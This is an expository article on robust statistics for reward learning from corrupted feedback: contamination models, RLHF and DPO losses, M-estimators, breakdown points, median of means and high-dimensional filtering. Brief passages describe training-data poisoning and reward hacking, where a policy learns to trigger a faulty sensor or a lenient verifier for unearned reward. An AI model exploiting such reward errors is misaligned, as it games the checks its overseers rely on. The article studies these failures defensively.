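# Robust statistics and reward learning from unreliable feedback

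## What does it mean for feedback to be corrupted?

Robust statistics is the study of how to estimate well when some of the data are wrong. John Tukey and Peter Huber founded it in the 1960s, and its basic problem has hardly changed since. Most of the measurements in a dataset are sound, but some are not, and nobody knows which. In reward learning, designers train a machine by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This means they don't have to specify what it should do in every case. The scores can come from an instrument, a person or a computer program, all of which make mistakes.

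Feedback is corrupted when the observed feedback differs from what the designer intended, whether by accident or on purpose. A rater who hits the wrong button corrupts the data, and so does a restaurant owner who posts fake reviews of a competitor. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists causes ranging from a data curator's mistakes to deliberate poisoning of a training set. This definition is harder to apply to questions of taste than to thermometer readings, because it is less clear what feedback was intended.

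### The reward-learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the loop with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat observes a state (the room's temperature), takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions. At first, it turns the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Over many tries, heating a cold room earns more reward than leaving the heater off, so training makes the thermostat more likely to do it.

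The standard formal version is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A bandit is a simpler problem, with no states. The learner faces K options, called arms, and each arm a gives a random reward with unknown mean μ(a). In every round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of a website that chooses which advert to show and earns money if the visitor clicks. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before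 each choice, but its choices don't affect later contexts. Language-model training usually takes this form, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. The next prompt comes from a dataset, regardless of what the model wrote.

Regret is the reward lost over a learning run compared with always taking the best action. If one advert draws clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 3%, showing the worse one 1,000 times gives an expected regret of 20 clicks. For a learner that works from a fixed dataset, the usual measure is the suboptimality gap, the difference in true value between the best policy and the learned one. When rewards are corrupted, Lykouris and colleagues calculate regret from the corrupted rewards, whereas *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) calculates it from the true mean rewards. Ignoring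 chance variation, the two results differ by at most twice the total corruption.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest feedback is a number, such as a click, a game score or a star rating. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the learner sees only the sum of the chosen action's true mean reward, random noise that averages to zero, and the corruption.

Numbers are harder to come by for the quality of an essay. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so designers collect comparisons and infer a reward from them. The inference needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

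P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to choose either. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. So even at a difference of 2, an honest rater picks the worse response 12% of the time, and a label that looks wrong need not be corrupt. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the predicted choices.

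Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. Call the response with the better label y₁. The first stage fits a reward model r by making the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) as small as possible over the comparisons. The quantity inside σ is the margin, the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other. The second stage adjusts the policy π to maximise

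E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the policy at the start of this stage, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference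 between two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, averaged over the comparisons:

−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] ).

A wrong label that would have bent the reward model in RLHF therefore acts on the policy directly in DPO.

The third source is an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that replaces the reward model in the RLHF objective with a verification function v(x, y). The function returns 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, and training maximises E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Some versions leave out the KL penalty. For example, the objective in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) is just the expected reward, and a rule computes each reward by checking the output against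 a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checks.

A verifier is the program or model that checks an answer. A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong. For example, an exact-match rule with the reference answer "0.5" rejects "1/2", and a small set of unit tests can pass a program with a bug that none of them triggers.

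### Four models of corruption

To prove anything about a learner that works from bad feedback, a researcher has to specify how bad the feedback can get. Researchers mostly use four models of corruption to do this.

| Model | Who chooses the errors | What the chooser knows | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Coin flips choose which observations; an adversary chooses what replaces them | The true distribution and the algorithm, but not the sample | The probability ε that any one observation is bad |
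| Strong contamination | An adversary chooses both | The whole clean dataset as well | The number of changes, at most εn out of n |
| Corruption budget | An adversary, round by round | Past rewards and choices, the current rewards, and the learner's current odds or even its current choice | The total size C of all the changes |
| Random label flips | Nobody | Nothing | The probability p of a flip |

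In Huber's model, the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of interest and Q can be any distribution. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) explains that the adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P and the algorithm. The adversary must choose Q before the sample is drawn, so the number of bad observations is random. It averages εn, but the model sets no upper limit on it, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out.

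*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines strong contamination as corruption by an adversary who inspects all n observations and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The adversary's ability to choose which good observations to remove can matter a great deal. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from regression that can be adapted to a chatbot. Suppose 5% of the rated questions are medical. An adversary who can corrupt any 5% of the ratings can corrupt all the medical ones, leaving no reliable information in the data about how to answer a medical question. If each rating instead had a 5% chance of being corrupted, about 95% of the medical ratings would survive.

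Seeing the sample often helps the adversary less than one might expect. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove that if an algorithm withstands an adversary who must commit in advance, then the same algorithm, run on a random subsample of a larger dataset, withstands an adversary who makes the same kinds of change after seeing all the data. The dataset may have to be much larger, since their bound on its size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. But Canonne and colleagues show that testing whether a high-dimensional Gaussian has mean zero can take strictly more data against an adversary who sees the sample, although estimating the mean does not.

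Huber's model is still not equivalent to strong contamination. The blind counterpart of strong contamination is an adversary who may reshape the whole distribution, shifting at most ε of the total probability, and can therefore target the medical questions. In that example the damage comes from targeting those questions, so an adversary who announced the plan beforehand would do just as much harm.

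The corruption budget suits learning that happens over time. Lykouris and colleagues take the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in each round, add these up over the run, and call the total C. Their adversary knows how likely the learner is to choose each arm, but not which one it will choose. The adversary in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* is stronger because it sees the chosen action first, and there C limits only the changes to the rewards of chosen actions. Neither budget restricts when the changes happen, so the adversary can make one large change, many small ones, or a burst at the start, when the learner has little other data.

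Random label flips are the mildest of the four kinds of corruption. Each binary label flips with probability p, which is below one half, independently of everything else. A label-only adversary instead chooses which labels to flip, but cannot change the inputs. Canonne and colleagues remark that random flips are computationally much easier to handle than flips chosen by such an adversary.

Authors use these names loosely, so comparing two results requires comparing their definitions. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, say they work in the standard Huber model, but they define an attacker who inspects a dataset of N comparisons and modifies up to εN of them arbitrarily. This is strong contamination, so their guarantees are stronger than the Huber label suggests. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning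 under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, choose the corrupted time steps at random, as Huber would, but the false reward may depend on the entire history up to that point, whereas Huber's Q is fixed beforehand. Chen and colleagues likewise let the adversary see the learner's action before choosing a false loss.

### A thousand ratings

Suppose 1,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 include 600 ones and 400 zeros, so the mean before corruption is 0.6, and the corruption level is 5%.

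A strong adversary can lower the mean to 0.55 by changing fifty of the 1s to 0s, or raise it to 0.65 by changing fifty of the 0s to 1s. Changing fifty ratings on this scale can't move the mean by more than 0.05, whatever the original data.

Under Huber contamination, the coin flips pick about fifty ratings, about thirty of them 1s and twenty 0s. If the adversary's distribution Q always returns 0, only the thirty 1s change, and the mean falls to about 0.57. If Q always returns 1, the mean rises to about 0.62. The expected shift reaches 0.05 only when all the honest ratings are at one end of the scale. The actual shift can be larger than expected because the number of replaced ratings is random. It is between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time, but in principle all 1,000 ratings could be replaced.

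Under a budget, allowing 5% of the largest possible total corruption gives C = 50. The overall mean can again move by at most 0.05, but the adversary can spread the change over many ratings instead of changing fifty by a full point each. Lowering all 600 of the 1s by a twelfth of a point moves the mean just as far, and no single rating stands out. The overall mean may also matter less than the average for each product. Suppose the ratings cover twenty products, with fifty ratings each. A strong adversary, or one who sees each choice before corrupting the reward, can concentrate all the corruption on the best product and lower its average from 1 to 0, while the mean of all 1,000 ratings moves by only 0.05.

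Random flips turn about thirty 1s into 0s and twenty 0s into 1s, so the mean falls to about 0.59. For an honest mean of m, the expected shift is 0.05 × (1 − 2m), which is zero at m = 0.5 and reaches 0.05 in size only if all the ratings agree. An analyst who knows the flip rate can correct the shift on average: (0.59 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.6.

No such correction exists against an adversary, because the analyst does not know which way the adversary pushed. If 60% of the ratings in a very large Huber-contaminated dataset are 1s, the honest proportion could be anything from 57.9% to 63.2%. Collecting ten times as many ratings does not narrow that range. Diakonikolas and Kane state more generally that when the fraction of contamination is fixed, the error does not shrink to zero however large the sample grows.

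The rating scale in this example limits how far a bad rating can move the mean. Without it, a single rating of a million would move the mean of 1,000 ratings by about a thousand. In robust statistics, the mean has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that any fraction of bad data, however small, can make it useless.

### Honest extremes

A strange-looking value can be genuine. Some quantities are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as the values grow. An advert that usually earns nothing but brings in a $1,000 sale once in every thousand showings is worth an average of $1 per showing. An analyst who deletes the sale as an outlier will conclude that the advert is worthless. If the sale was fraudulent, the log would contain the same entry, and an analyst who kept it would overvalue the advert.

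The designer wants to estimate the advert's true value. Rare honest sales are part of that value, so the plain average settles on it with enough showings. Fraudulent sales are not part of it, and if a fixed share of the log is fraudulent, more showings bring more fraud. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, prove that any estimator that withstands strong contamination and uses no randomness of its own also copes with heavy-tailed honest data, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. They also show that the converse is false, since some estimators that are optimal for heavy tails break down when an adversary corrupts the data.

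Defending against corruption therefore also protects an analyst from honest extremes, but it reduces accuracy. Diakonikolas and Kane explain by how much. Suppose the analyst knows only that the honest data have standard deviation σ. A fraction ε of the observations can then sit about σ/√ε from the rest without breaking that assumption, which moves the mean by about σ√ε. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can fake such a group or erase a real one, and no estimator can tell which has happened. At ε = 5%, this leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.22σ. For Gaussian data, where honest values that far out are very rare, the unavoidable error is only proportional to ε.

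Maity and Mitra face this difficulty in reinforcement learning when they assume only that honest rewards have finite variance. The error of their mean estimator then grows with √ε, whereas it grows with ε when the rewards lie in a known interval.

Comparisons have a similar problem. If the true difference in reward is 2 and 5% of the labels flip at random, the better response wins 84% of the time instead of 88%. Honest raters would produce the same 84% if the true difference were 1.68.

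### Errors that wait and errors that come along

All four models treat the level of corruption as a parameter (ε, C or p) that does not depend on the learner. The adversary may watch the learner closely, but nothing the learner does can raise the limit. Real feedback may not behave this way.

The sensor that issues the thermostat's rewards could be faulty in different ways. It might glitch at random, spoiling 5% of the readings whatever the thermostat does, or it might stick at 70°F for a minute each time the heater switches on. On the first day, while the thermostat is still trying things at random, both faults might spoil 5% of the rewards, and an engineer reading the log would calculate the same error rate for either fault. But with the second fault, the thermostat can learn to switch the heater on for a second every minute and collect full reward in a freezing room. This fault is an exploitable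 error, a wrongly granted reward that the policy can learn to trigger. There are formal models for this case too, such as the corrupt reward decision process, in which the error depends on the learner's state.

Either kind of corruption can occur in language model training. A rater who misclicks one time in twenty resembles the first sensor. A verifier that accepts any answer in one odd format resembles the second, and its measured error rate stays low only while the model seldom writes in that format. The penalty in the RLHF objective addresses a similar problem. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, which implies that the reward model is less accurate elsewhere.

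Any result about learning from bad feedback depends on whether the errors are fixed in advance or the learner's behaviour changes how often it encounters them. A theorem for 5% corruption covers the first case. In the second, the error rate can change with the policy, so a measurement of 5% describes only the policy that was running at the time.

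## How do robust estimators limit the effect of bad data?

Suppose ten people score a chatbot's answer. Nine give it 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and a software fault records the tenth score as 1000. The nine good scores average 5, but all ten average 104.5. The median, the middle value after sorting (or the average of the middle two), is 5, and would still be 5 if the fault had recorded a million.

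This protection makes estimates less accurate when the data are clean. On clean, normally distributed data, the median of 1,000 observations is only about as accurate as the mean of 640. Much of robust statistics is a search for estimators that resist bad data nearly as well as the median but are more accurate on clean data.

### Errors too small to notice

In 1960 John Tukey showed that errors much milder than an obvious score of 1000 also do damage. He took normally distributed data and replaced up to 10% of it with draws from a normal distribution three times as wide. Hampel (1973) reports in *Robust Estimation* that at 10% replacement, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, which is worse than the median. An efficiency of 70% means that the best estimator would get the same accuracy from 70% of the data. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 6% of the observations before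 averaging keeps its efficiency above about 95% from 0 to 10% replacement.

Bad data affected estimates of spread more. On exactly normal data, the mean absolute deviation is 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. In Tukey's model, it becomes the more efficient of the two once 0.18% of the observations come from the wider distribution. Nobody could spot these roughly two observations in a thousand by looking at the data, and real data usually contain a larger share of bad values. Hampel collected error rates from engineering, medicine and seismology, and concluded that 5–10% of wrong values is "the rule rather than the exception".

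Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls Tukey's recognition of this problem his most decisive contribution to the field. Others, including Huber and Hampel, built the theory. Huber's 1964 paper introduced both the contamination model now named after him and the estimator best suited to it. Hampel introduced the breakdown point and the influence function in his 1968 doctoral thesis. His *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) used the influence function to study trimmed means, Huber's estimator and several others.

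### M-estimators

An M-estimator is the value T that minimises a sum of losses, one for each observation:

ρ(x₁ − T) + ρ(x₂ − T) + … + ρ(xₙ − T).

With ρ(t) = t² the estimate is the mean, and with ρ(t) = |t| it is the median. The derivative of ρ, written ψ, acts like the pull of each observation on the estimate. At the minimum the values ψ(xᵢ − T) add up to zero, so the pulls balance. For the mean, the pull is proportional to distance, so the score of 1000 drags the estimate up to 104.5, where its distance of 895.5 equals the combined distance of the nine good scores.

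Huber's estimator limits the pull. Its loss is t²/2 when t is between −k and k, and k|t| − k²/2 beyond that, so ψ(t) equals t up to the cut-off k and stays at k from there on. A very large k gives the mean and a very small one gives the median. The usual choice is k = 1.345 when the good data have a standard deviation of about 1. In the example, the score of 1000 then pulls with a force of 1.345 and the other nine pull in proportion to distance, which gives

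(45 − 9T) + 1.345 = 0, so T ≈ 5.15.

Some of the losses used in preference learning cap the pull of a single comparison in a similar way.

If the spread of the data is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it with a method that also resists bad data. The standard deviation of all ten scores is about 315. Setting the cut-off k to 1.345 times this value would make it 423 and the Huber estimate 52. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) gives the common remedy, setting k to 1.345 × MAD / 0.6745. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median, and 0.6745 is its value for a standard normal distribution. The MAD of the ten scores is 0.5, so k is about 1 and the Huber estimate is 5.14.

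### The influence function

How much can a small amount of bad data move an estimate, depending on where the bad data lie? Let T(F) be the value that an estimator settles on when it has unlimited data from a distribution F. Now move a share ε of the probability to a single point x, and call the new distribution F_ε. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate responds:

IF(x) = limit of [T(F_ε) − T(F)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero.

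If F has mean μ, then F_ε has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the influence function of the mean is IF(x) = x − μ. Its magnitude grows without limit as x moves away from μ.

Suppose that x lies above the median m and that F has density f(m) at m. Half of the new distribution must lie below the new median t, so (1 − ε)F(t) = 1/2, which makes F(t) roughly 1/2 + ε/2. The median therefore moves up by about ε/(2f(m)). The shift depends on which side of the median x is on, but not on how far away it is, so IF(x) is 1/(2f(m)) for x above the median and −1/(2f(m)) for x below it. For normal data with standard deviation σ, the influence is about 1.25σ in either direction.

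For Huber's estimator, the new point adds a pull of εψ(x − T). The estimate has to move by some small amount h to restore the balance. As it moves, only the observations within k of it change their pull, so the total pull of the good data changes by about h times the probability of being within k. Setting the two equal gives

IF(x) = ψ(x − T) / P(|X − T| ≤ k).

For normal data with k = 1.345σ, the maximum of the Huber estimator's influence function is 1.345σ/0.821, or 1.64σ. If 5% of the data are bad and all lie far out on one side, the predicted shift is about 0.08σ, compared with 0.06σ for the median.

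Tukey proposed a version for actual datasets, the sensitivity curve. It is the change in the estimate when one observation is added to a sample, multiplied by the new sample size. Adding 1000 to the nine good scores gives 995 for the mean, which is exactly x − μ. It gives 1.49 for Huber's estimator and zero for the median.

### The breakdown point

The influence function describes how a small amount of contamination affects an estimate. For larger amounts, the breakdown point gives the smallest fraction of bad data that can make the estimate useless. This fraction is zero for the mean and one half for the median.

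When one of the ten scores is 1000, a 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest scores and gives 41/8 = 5.125. If one of the 6s also becomes 1000, one bad score survives the trimming and the trimmed mean jumps to 129, while Huber's estimator moves only to 5.21. If the other 6 and one of the 5s become 1000 too, making four bad scores, Huber's estimator gives 5.67 and the median is still 5. With five bad scores, the median is 502.5, and every value between about 6 and 999 solves the Huber equation.

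| Estimator | Estimate from the ten scores | Largest influence, normal data | Efficiency, normal data | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 104.5 | Unlimited | 100% | 0 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 5.125 | 1.60σ | 94% | 10% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 5.15 | 1.64σ | 95% | 50% |
| Median | 5 | 1.25σ | 64% | 50% |

The trimmed mean and Huber's estimator are nearly the same on clean data and for small amounts of contamination. Huber's estimator keeps extreme values but limits their pull. Trimming discards them, but removing the 1000 also removes a 4 from the other end, so the bad score still raises the estimate a little. Tukey thought it would be gentler to replace extreme values with their nearest remaining neighbours, which he called Winsorizing. According to Huber, trimming later turned out to do what Winsorizing was supposed to do.

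A higher breakdown point is not always worth having. Huber considers it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% as to use a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

Less dramatic errors also matter. Hampel re-examined ten measurements from 1905 of how much longer people slept on one drug than on another. Textbooks had reprinted them for decades as an example of normally distributed data, although one value, 4.6, is well above the rest. The mean is 1.58, while ten robust estimates all fall between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. The interval for a 20% trimmed mean is about half as wide, from 0.87 to 1.79.

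### Huber's minimax result

Suppose the good data are normal and a known fraction ε of the data is contamination, which can have any distribution symmetric around the true value. Huber proved that, among M-estimators, his minimizes the largest variance that such contamination can cause in a large sample, with k depending on ε.

In the proof, a statistician plays a game against an adversary who chooses the contamination. The adversary does the most harm by making the data follow a normal distribution in the middle, with tails that fall off exponentially. More extreme outliers would do less harm because values that obviously don't belong are easier to discount. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for this worst-case distribution, and its variance is no larger under any other allowed contamination.

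A formula in UBC's *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, makes the trade-off visible. If V is the estimator's variance on clean normal data (multiplied by the sample size) and γ is its largest influence, then the worst-case variance is

V/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)².

The mean has the smallest V but an unlimited γ. The median has the smallest γ of any location M-estimator with a non-decreasing ψ, but its V is 1.57. At ε = 5%, the formula gives infinity for the mean, 1.74 for the median and 1.26 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. Statisticians chose this k because it gives 95% efficiency on normal data, so matching the mean's precision on clean data takes about 5% more data. It is also the minimax choice when ε is about 6%, which is close to the error rates Hampel found.

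Hampel had posed a different problem, which was to find the estimator with the smallest variance on clean data when its largest influence may not exceed a given limit. The solution is again Huber's estimator. The lecture notes prove that the two problems are mathematically equivalent but describe Hampel's as more meaningful.

The weak point of Huber's theorem is its assumption that errors are symmetric. Symmetric errors cancel on average, so they only add variance, which more data reduces. But errors in feedback are often mostly in one direction, as with fake reviews. If 5% of the data lie far out on one side, Huber's estimator has a bias of about 0.09σ regardless of sample size, which exceeds the random error once there are a couple of hundred observations. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar dropped the symmetry assumption and looked for estimators that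 keep a combination of bias and variance small.

### Redescending estimators

In Huber's estimator, the score of 1000 still has as much influence as any observation can have. Hampel proposed letting the influence fall back to zero for distant values. In one of his versions, called 25A, an observation's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate up to 2.5 units, stays constant up to 4.5, and then declines to zero at 9.5. With a unit of 1, 25A gives exactly 5 for the ten scores, which is the average of the nine good scores.

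Statisticians call these estimators redescending. According to *Robust statistics* (Hampel, 2001), Huber's estimator typically loses 10–20% in efficiency when there are distant outliers, while a redescending estimator avoids this loss and does only marginally worse in the conditions for which Huber's is optimal. Deleting outliers by a fixed rule and averaging the rest also loses at least 10–20% in efficiency compared with better robust methods. Such rules handle borderline cases poorly, because a tiny change in a value can decide whether it counts fully or not at all.

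The danger is that the balance equation can have several solutions. With 25A and the ten scores, T = 5 solves it, but so does T = 1000, where the bad score exerts no pull and the good ones are too far away to count. The mean, T = 104.5, is also a solution, because every score is more than 9.5 units away. A program that starts its search from the mean will therefore stop immediately and return it. Starting from the median solves the problem here, but in high dimensions a reliable starting point is harder to find. Huber also thinks the pull in Tukey's biweight, a popular redescending estimator, declines too steeply, though he grants that users may not notice the flaw.

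A redescending estimator also discards valid outliers. If nine raters give an answer a middling score and the tenth gives it −50 because the answer recommends a fatal dose, the estimate will be the same as it would be without the tenth score. Hampel advises setting outliers aside for separate treatment, since some are the most important observations in the sample.

### What if the designer wants the mean?

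All of these estimators estimate the centre of the bulk of the data, which is also the mean when the data are roughly symmetric. But for the advert that earns $1,000 once in a thousand showings, the median is $0 and the mean is $1, and the designer wants the mean. In 1973 Hampel thought robust methods could not handle such problems. For data like incomes, his advice was to take great care with the tails and otherwise "hope and pray".

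Later work gives guarantees for estimating the mean itself, for any distribution with a finite variance σ². The ordinary average has a weak guarantee even when no data are corrupted. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* that the best general error bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for the average of n observations is of order σ/√(δn). Better estimators achieve order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), which is what the average achieves on normal data. With 1,000 observations and a 0.1% chance of failure, the first expression equals σ and the second about 0.08σ, ignoring constants.

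The trimmed mean is one of the better estimators, and it also withstands strong contamination. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, remove ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉ observations from each end, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. For 1,000 ratings with 5% corruption and δ = 1%, that is 56 from each end. With probability 1 − δ, the error is then at most a constant times

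σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

The theorem has nothing to offer for ten scores, where the same rule would remove seven from each end.

The √ε is easiest to explain with the version that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, which uses half of the data to choose a lower and an upper cut-off, clips the other half to those limits, and averages the clipped values. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of the honest values lie more than σ/√ε from the mean, so cut-offs that clip a little more than a fraction ε at each end lie within about that distance. A bad value can then be wrong by at most about σ/√ε, and a fraction ε of such values moves the average by at most about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. Clipping also changes some honest values, but because the variance is finite, this shifts the average by at most order σ√ε as well. The rate matches the unavoidable error that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, so no estimator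 can improve on it.

More knowledge about the honest data allows tighter cut-offs. If the honest data have tails as light as a normal distribution's, the cut-offs lie at about σ√(log(1/ε)), and the corruption term falls to order εσ√(log(1/ε)). Maity and Mitra use these estimators in a robust form of Q-learning and, when the honest values lie in a known interval of width R, clip at its ends. This leaves every honest value unchanged and limits the error of each bad value to R, so the corruption term is of order εR.

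The interval bound scales with ε and the variance bound with √ε, but the interval bound can still be the larger one because R can be much larger than σ. For the ratings of 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.6, σ is 0.49, so at ε = 5% the interval gives a bound of 0.05 and the variance gives 0.11. For the advert, R is $1,000 and σ is about $32, so the interval gives $50 and the variance gives $7, both too large to help much in estimating a mean of $1.

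The analyst also has to choose ε, whose true value nobody knows in practice. Lugosi and Mendelson show that an upper bound is enough, but the guaranteed error then depends on that bound. Assuming 20% corruption when there is only 2% makes the guaranteed error about three times as large.

### Median of means

Median of means is an alternative from the 1980s. The analyst shuffles the data, splits it into k blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. One shuffle of the ten scores gives the blocks (4, 6), (4, 5), (5, 5), (5, 6) and (5, 1000). Their averages are 5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 502.5, and the median is 5. A different shuffle could give 5.5.

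Averaging within blocks keeps the estimate close to the mean, and taking the median of those averages limits the damage from bad blocks. Each bad observation spoils at most one block, so with more than 2εn blocks the spoilt ones are always a minority. The best block size is the largest this allows, a little under 1/(2ε) observations. The average of a block that size typically misses the mean by about σ√ε, and the median of the block averages has about the same error.

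This argument suggests the same rate as the trimmed mean, but until recently median of means had been proved optimal under adversarial contamination only for normal data. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that it is optimal for all distributions with finite variance, with up to 40% of the data corrupted. The paper also proves optimality for distributions with infinite variance if the average of |X − μ|^(1+r) is finite for some r between 0 and 1. The corruption term is then of order ε^(r/(1+r)).

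On light-tailed data, median of means is less accurate than the trimmed mean. De Juan and Mazuelas show that its corruption error can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the trimmed mean achieves ε√(log(1/ε)). At ε = 1%, these are 0.046σ and 0.021σ, ignoring constants. A rough calculation explains the exponent. If each block holds m observations, an adversary can spoil a fraction εm of the blocks. Block averages have a spread of about σ/√m, so their median moves by about εm × σ/√m = εσ√m. Smaller blocks reduce this error, but if the honest distribution is skewed, the median of the block averages also differs from the mean by about σ/m, which grows as blocks shrink. The two errors are equal at m = ε^(−2/3), where each is ε^(2/3)σ. The second error disappears if the distribution is symmetric, and de Juan and Mazuelas prove an error of order ε for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the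 normal.

The constants in these theorems are too loose to guide practice. For 1,000 ratings with 5% corruption and δ = 1%, the rule for choosing k requires at least 530 blocks, so each block holds a single rating and the estimator is just the median.

### Many dimensions

Training a model usually involves averaging vectors, such as the direction in which each comparison would change the model's parameters. Taking the median of each coordinate separately limits the effect of bad data on each coordinate, but the total error grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose the honest vectors have 10,000 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an adversary replaces 5% of the vectors with (1, 1, …, 1). Each coordinate's median rises by about 0.066, so the total distance from the true mean is about 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6. In d dimensions, if a fraction ε of the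 vectors is corrupted, the error is of order ε√d, although the best possible error for normal data is of order ε in any dimension.

Removing vectors that look suspicious on their own wouldn't help, because a value of 1 is normal in any coordinate and the bad vectors have a length of 100, like typical honest ones.

Some estimators avoid the factor of √d, but for a long time nobody knew how to compute them in reasonable time. For example, Lugosi and Mendelson's extension of the trimmed mean to many dimensions has a corruption term of order √ε times the standard deviation in the direction where the uncorrupted data vary most, but computing it directly takes time exponential in d.

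In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors found efficient methods, as did Lai, Rao and Vempala. Both groups used the fact that bad data can't move the average far without increasing the variance in some direction. In the example, the honest vectors have a standard deviation of 1 along the diagonal, while the bad ones all sit at 100. The bad vectors raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 476.

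The method of Diakonikolas, Kane and their colleagues is called filtering:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining data.
2. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would show, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, project the data onto that direction, remove points with a probability that increases with their distance from the centre, and go back to the first step.

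Each round removes more bad points than good ones on average, and the bad points that survive can shift the average only a little. If a fraction ε of the data shifts the average by Δ in some direction, those points must lie about Δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. When the filter stops, the variance is at most a constant times σ² in every direction, so Δ is at most of order σ√ε. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension. For normal data with a known covariance, a stricter stopping rule reduces the error to order ε√(log(1/ε)).

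Lai, Rao and Vempala instead use the covariance matrix to find the half of the directions with the least variance. They accept the average in those directions, because bad data can't have moved it much where the variance is low, and repeat the procedure in the other half. Their error still grows with the dimension d, but only in proportion to √(log d), which is about 3 for 10,000 dimensions, whereas √d is 100.

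With filtering, the error due to corruption does not grow with the dimension, but the amount of data needed does. Lugosi and Mendelson report that the efficient estimator of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of (d/ε) log d observations. The designer must also know roughly how much uncorrupted data vary, because otherwise the filter cannot distinguish an inflated variance from a normal one.

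### When most of the data are bad

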